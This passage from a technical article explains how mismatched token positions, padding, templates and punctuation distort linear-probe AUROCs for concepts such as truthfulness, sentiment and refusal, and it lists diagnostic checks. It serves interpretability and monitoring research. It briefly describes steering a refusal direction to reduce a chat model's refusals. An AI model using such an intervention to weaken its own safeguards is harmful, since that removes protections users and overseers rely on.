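| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 (−0.126 to −0.078) |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 (−0.063 to −0.025) |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 (−0.106 to −0.050) |
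| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 (−0.076 to −0.034) |

The maximum did worse in all six cases, and every interval for the difference excludes zero. The differences remained significant after correcting for all 18 comparisons. They are also larger than they look, because AUROCs near 1 have little room to differ. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variance, the fall in AUROC from 0.969 to 0.868 for truthfulness in Gemma means that the gap between the class means shrank from 2.6 standard deviations to 1.6.

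Sadeghi and Becker conclude that a direction fitted at the last token doesn't transfer to scoring every token. They caution that they never re-estimated the directions over all token positions, and they leave open whether directions fitted that way would do worse than the last-token reading. They also tried directions fitted on each text's average activation and scored with the maximum, and these never beat the last-token reading.

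The experiment also can't show how much of the loss comes from offsets, to which the maximum is especially sensitive. Suppose every review contains a common word with an offset of 8, while the last token has an offset of 3 and the concept adds 2 there. The maximum is then 8 whether or not the concept is present, even though the concept still adds 2 at the last token. Rotation would also lower the AUROC, as would the maximum's tendency to rise with length. Subtracting an average score for each token type before taking the maximum would help separate these explanations.

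Sadeghi and Becker also refitted the directions on each text's average activations and scored new texts on their averages. This lowered the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and raised it by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, although no increase was significant after the correction. The losses are therefore much smaller when fitting and scoring match, but part of the improvement may come from replacing the maximum with the mean.

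### How a mismatch enters unnoticed

Few researchers deliberately fit at one token and score at another. Usually the code reads the last token both times, but that token differs between fitting and scoring.

Padding is a common cause of this mismatch. Suppose a batch contains a prompt of 16 tokens and one of 40. If the software pads on the right, position −1 for the shorter prompt is a padding token, 24 places after its last real token. The padding token can attend to the prompt, so its activation may still contain some information about the request. The AUROC can then be well above 0.5, and the researcher may never suspect an error. If the software pads on the left, position −1 is the last real token of each prompt, but the real tokens can attend to the padding before them unless a mask prevents this.

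*Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat* tested how left padding affects a refusal direction. The author fitted the direction at the final token twice, once from prompts in left-padded batches and once from prompts processed one at a time, then computed the cosine between the two versions at each layer.

| Layer | Cosine between the two versions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.77 |
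| 8 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 11 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.99 |

The versions agreed closely from about layer 15 but differed clearly in layers 7 to 10. Harmful and safe prompts were not yet stably separated in those earlier layers, so the difference in means may have been small and easily disturbed there. The test doesn't identify what the padding changed, but it shows that this kind of error can be large in some layers and undetectable a few layers later, where a researcher might check. The batched direction also required a stronger intervention at layer 15, 1.0 instead of 0.75, to reduce refusals by a similar amount.

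Leaving out the generation prompt also changes which token is last. If the fitting script adds the assistant header and the monitoring script doesn't, every monitoring score has the wrong offset, and the old threshold no longer applies. If only some of the data lack the header, the score correlates with whatever distinguishes those data from the rest.

A trailing newline in the user's text has a similar effect at the last instruction token. People who paste a paragraph often include one, while people who type a short question usually don't. The direction is then often read at a newline for pasted text and at a word or question mark for typed questions. The concept's own effect can also be smaller at a newline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the vector they read at a newline was far shorter than the one at the last content token. Some tokenizers merge a full stop with the line breaks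 after it, so removing the newline also changes the token that contains the full stop.

Adding a reasoning marker changes which token ends the prompt. Kim and colleagues included the marker in their model's prompts only at inference, so a direction fitted at the final prompt token during training would later have been scored on the marker. The marker can also confound comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues compared how well prompt activations separate attack prompts from harmless ones in models trained with and without reasoning, and found the widest margin in the model trained to reason with reinforcement learning. If they read each model at the end of its own template, the margins reflect a difference in tokens as well as in training.

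An injected system prompt can shift the score even when it is read at the same token. If a company adds instructions to the system prompt after fitting a probe like that of Goel and colleagues, it may get different scores for the same user messages. The persona results of Gilg and colleagues suggest that the shift isn't always constant.

Scores read at the last token can mislead when stored logs mix prompts with complete conversations. The last token ends the assistant header in a prompt, but in a complete conversation it ends the reply or is a marker after it. If a service stores only the prompt when it blocks a request, and the whole conversation otherwise, the position of the last token depends on whether the service blocked the request. A direction can then appear to predict blocking just because its scores differ between the two positions.

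Finally, two sets of prompts can differ in their final punctuation. Suppose that 80% of the harmful prompts and 40% of the harmless ones ended without punctuation, as in the few examples that Arditi and colleagues printed. Suppose also that the offset was 8 at a word and 3 at a punctuation mark, and that harmfulness had no effect on the score. The harmful prompts would still average 7 and the harmless ones 5, for an AUROC of 0.70.

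*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) gives an example of how much formatting can matter. It trained linear probes on numbered sentences, using networks with random weights, and tested them on new text without refitting. Accuracy was 20.6% to 28.9% when the new sentences were also numbered, but 11.1% to 12.2% when the numbers were removed from the same text. Removing the numbers shortened the input, which changed the token positions and the distance to the token being read. The paper adds that such a failure doesn't prove that the information is missing from the activations.

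### Checks for each error

Most of these errors become visible when a researcher prints the tokens that the code reads. Scores alone rarely expose them.

| Error | What the code reads as the last token | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Padding on the right | Padding, except in the longest text | Print the token read |
| Padding on the left without a mask | The right token, with an altered activation | Run prompts alone and in a batch, and compare |
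| Missing generation prompt | The end-of-turn marker | Print the token read |
| Trailing newline | A newline instead of the last word | Count the tokens read in each class |
| Added reasoning marker | The marker | Print the token, then sweep positions |
| Injected system prompt | The right token, in a different context | Print the whole prompt, then refit with it |
| Prompts mixed with conversations | The header in some texts, the end of a reply in others | Centre and score each type separately |
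| Different end punctuation | A word in one class, a mark in the other | Fix the final token |

To check which token is being read, the researcher can print its text, its number in the vocabulary and its position from the end for a random sample of texts from every class and source. The number distinguishes a single line break from a double one, which look similar on screen. At a template position, the token should be the same for every text. At the last instruction token, the researcher can compare how often the most common tokens appear in each class.

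At a template position, a nonzero difference in means before the first layer is another sign that the code read different tokens. In the Qwen-1.8B test, the comparison at layer 0 produced undefined numbers. Dividing a zero vector by its length has this result, so the code was probably reading the same token in every prompt.

Activations from single prompts normally differ slightly from those computed in batches. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* reports that even repeated runs of the same computation didn't always reproduce stored activations within the researchers' tolerance. But a cosine of 0.69 between two directions is far too low for rounding to be a likely explanation.

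To test transfer between positions, a researcher can fit a direction at each candidate position and use each direction to score held-out texts at every position. Llama-3 has six candidates, the last instruction token and the five template tokens after it, which gives a table of 36 AUROCs per layer. A low value off the diagonal shows that the concept's direction or spread changes between the two positions. High values on the diagonal, where the fitting and scoring positions are the same, don't imply good transfer. Gilg and colleagues, for example, got nearly equal results at different template tokens, but they used a separate probe for each token.

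They did build a full table for layers. Probes from any layer after about layer 26 worked well in the other late layers, but probes transferred poorly between early and late layers in both directions. A position table can reveal similar blocks, and a researcher who finds one can average the directions within it. If the average covers all the positions in the decomposition, the remainders cancel, leaving only the difference in text means.

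The best of 36 values is likely partly luck, so the researcher should choose the position on one part of the held-out data and report the result on another. Sadeghi and Becker did this for directions.

To centre the scores, the researcher groups them by position, and also by token where the token varies, then subtracts from each score its group's average or the midpoint of the group's class averages. If the AUROC over all the data changes much after centring, offsets were affecting the original figure. Averages from small groups are noisy, so rare tokens are better grouped together or left out. A monitor that scores one text at a time can't compute these averages itself, so it needs stored values from reference texts that end the same way as the texts it will score.

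Running every text through the same template, with the same settings for the header and the reasoning marker, makes the final token identical. For texts without a template, the researcher can add the same closing character to each. This removes the effect of the final token itself, but the added tokens can still attend to the original punctuation. It also moves the reading to a later position, which in a chat prompt may track refusal more than harmfulness. To keep the reading on the instruction, the researcher can instead match the endings, so that each class has the same proportions of texts ending in a question mark, a full stop and a word.

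The usual shuffled-label check assigns labels to texts at random and repeats the fitting and scoring. The AUROC should be near 0.5, and a clearly higher value means that information has leaked from the test data into the fitting or the choice of position. With 100 texts in each class, the AUROC from one shuffle varies by about 0.04 around 0.5, so a single run isn't enough.

Shuffling all the labels doesn't detect position mismatch, because it also destroys the link between label and position. Shuffling them only among texts read at the same position preserves that link. In the example where 80 long prompts and 20 short ones contain the concept, a full shuffle gives an AUROC of about 0.5 for the raw scores, and a shuffle within each position gives about 0.80. A score that perfectly identified the position and nothing else would also reach 0.80, so that is the baseline for the raw 0.96.
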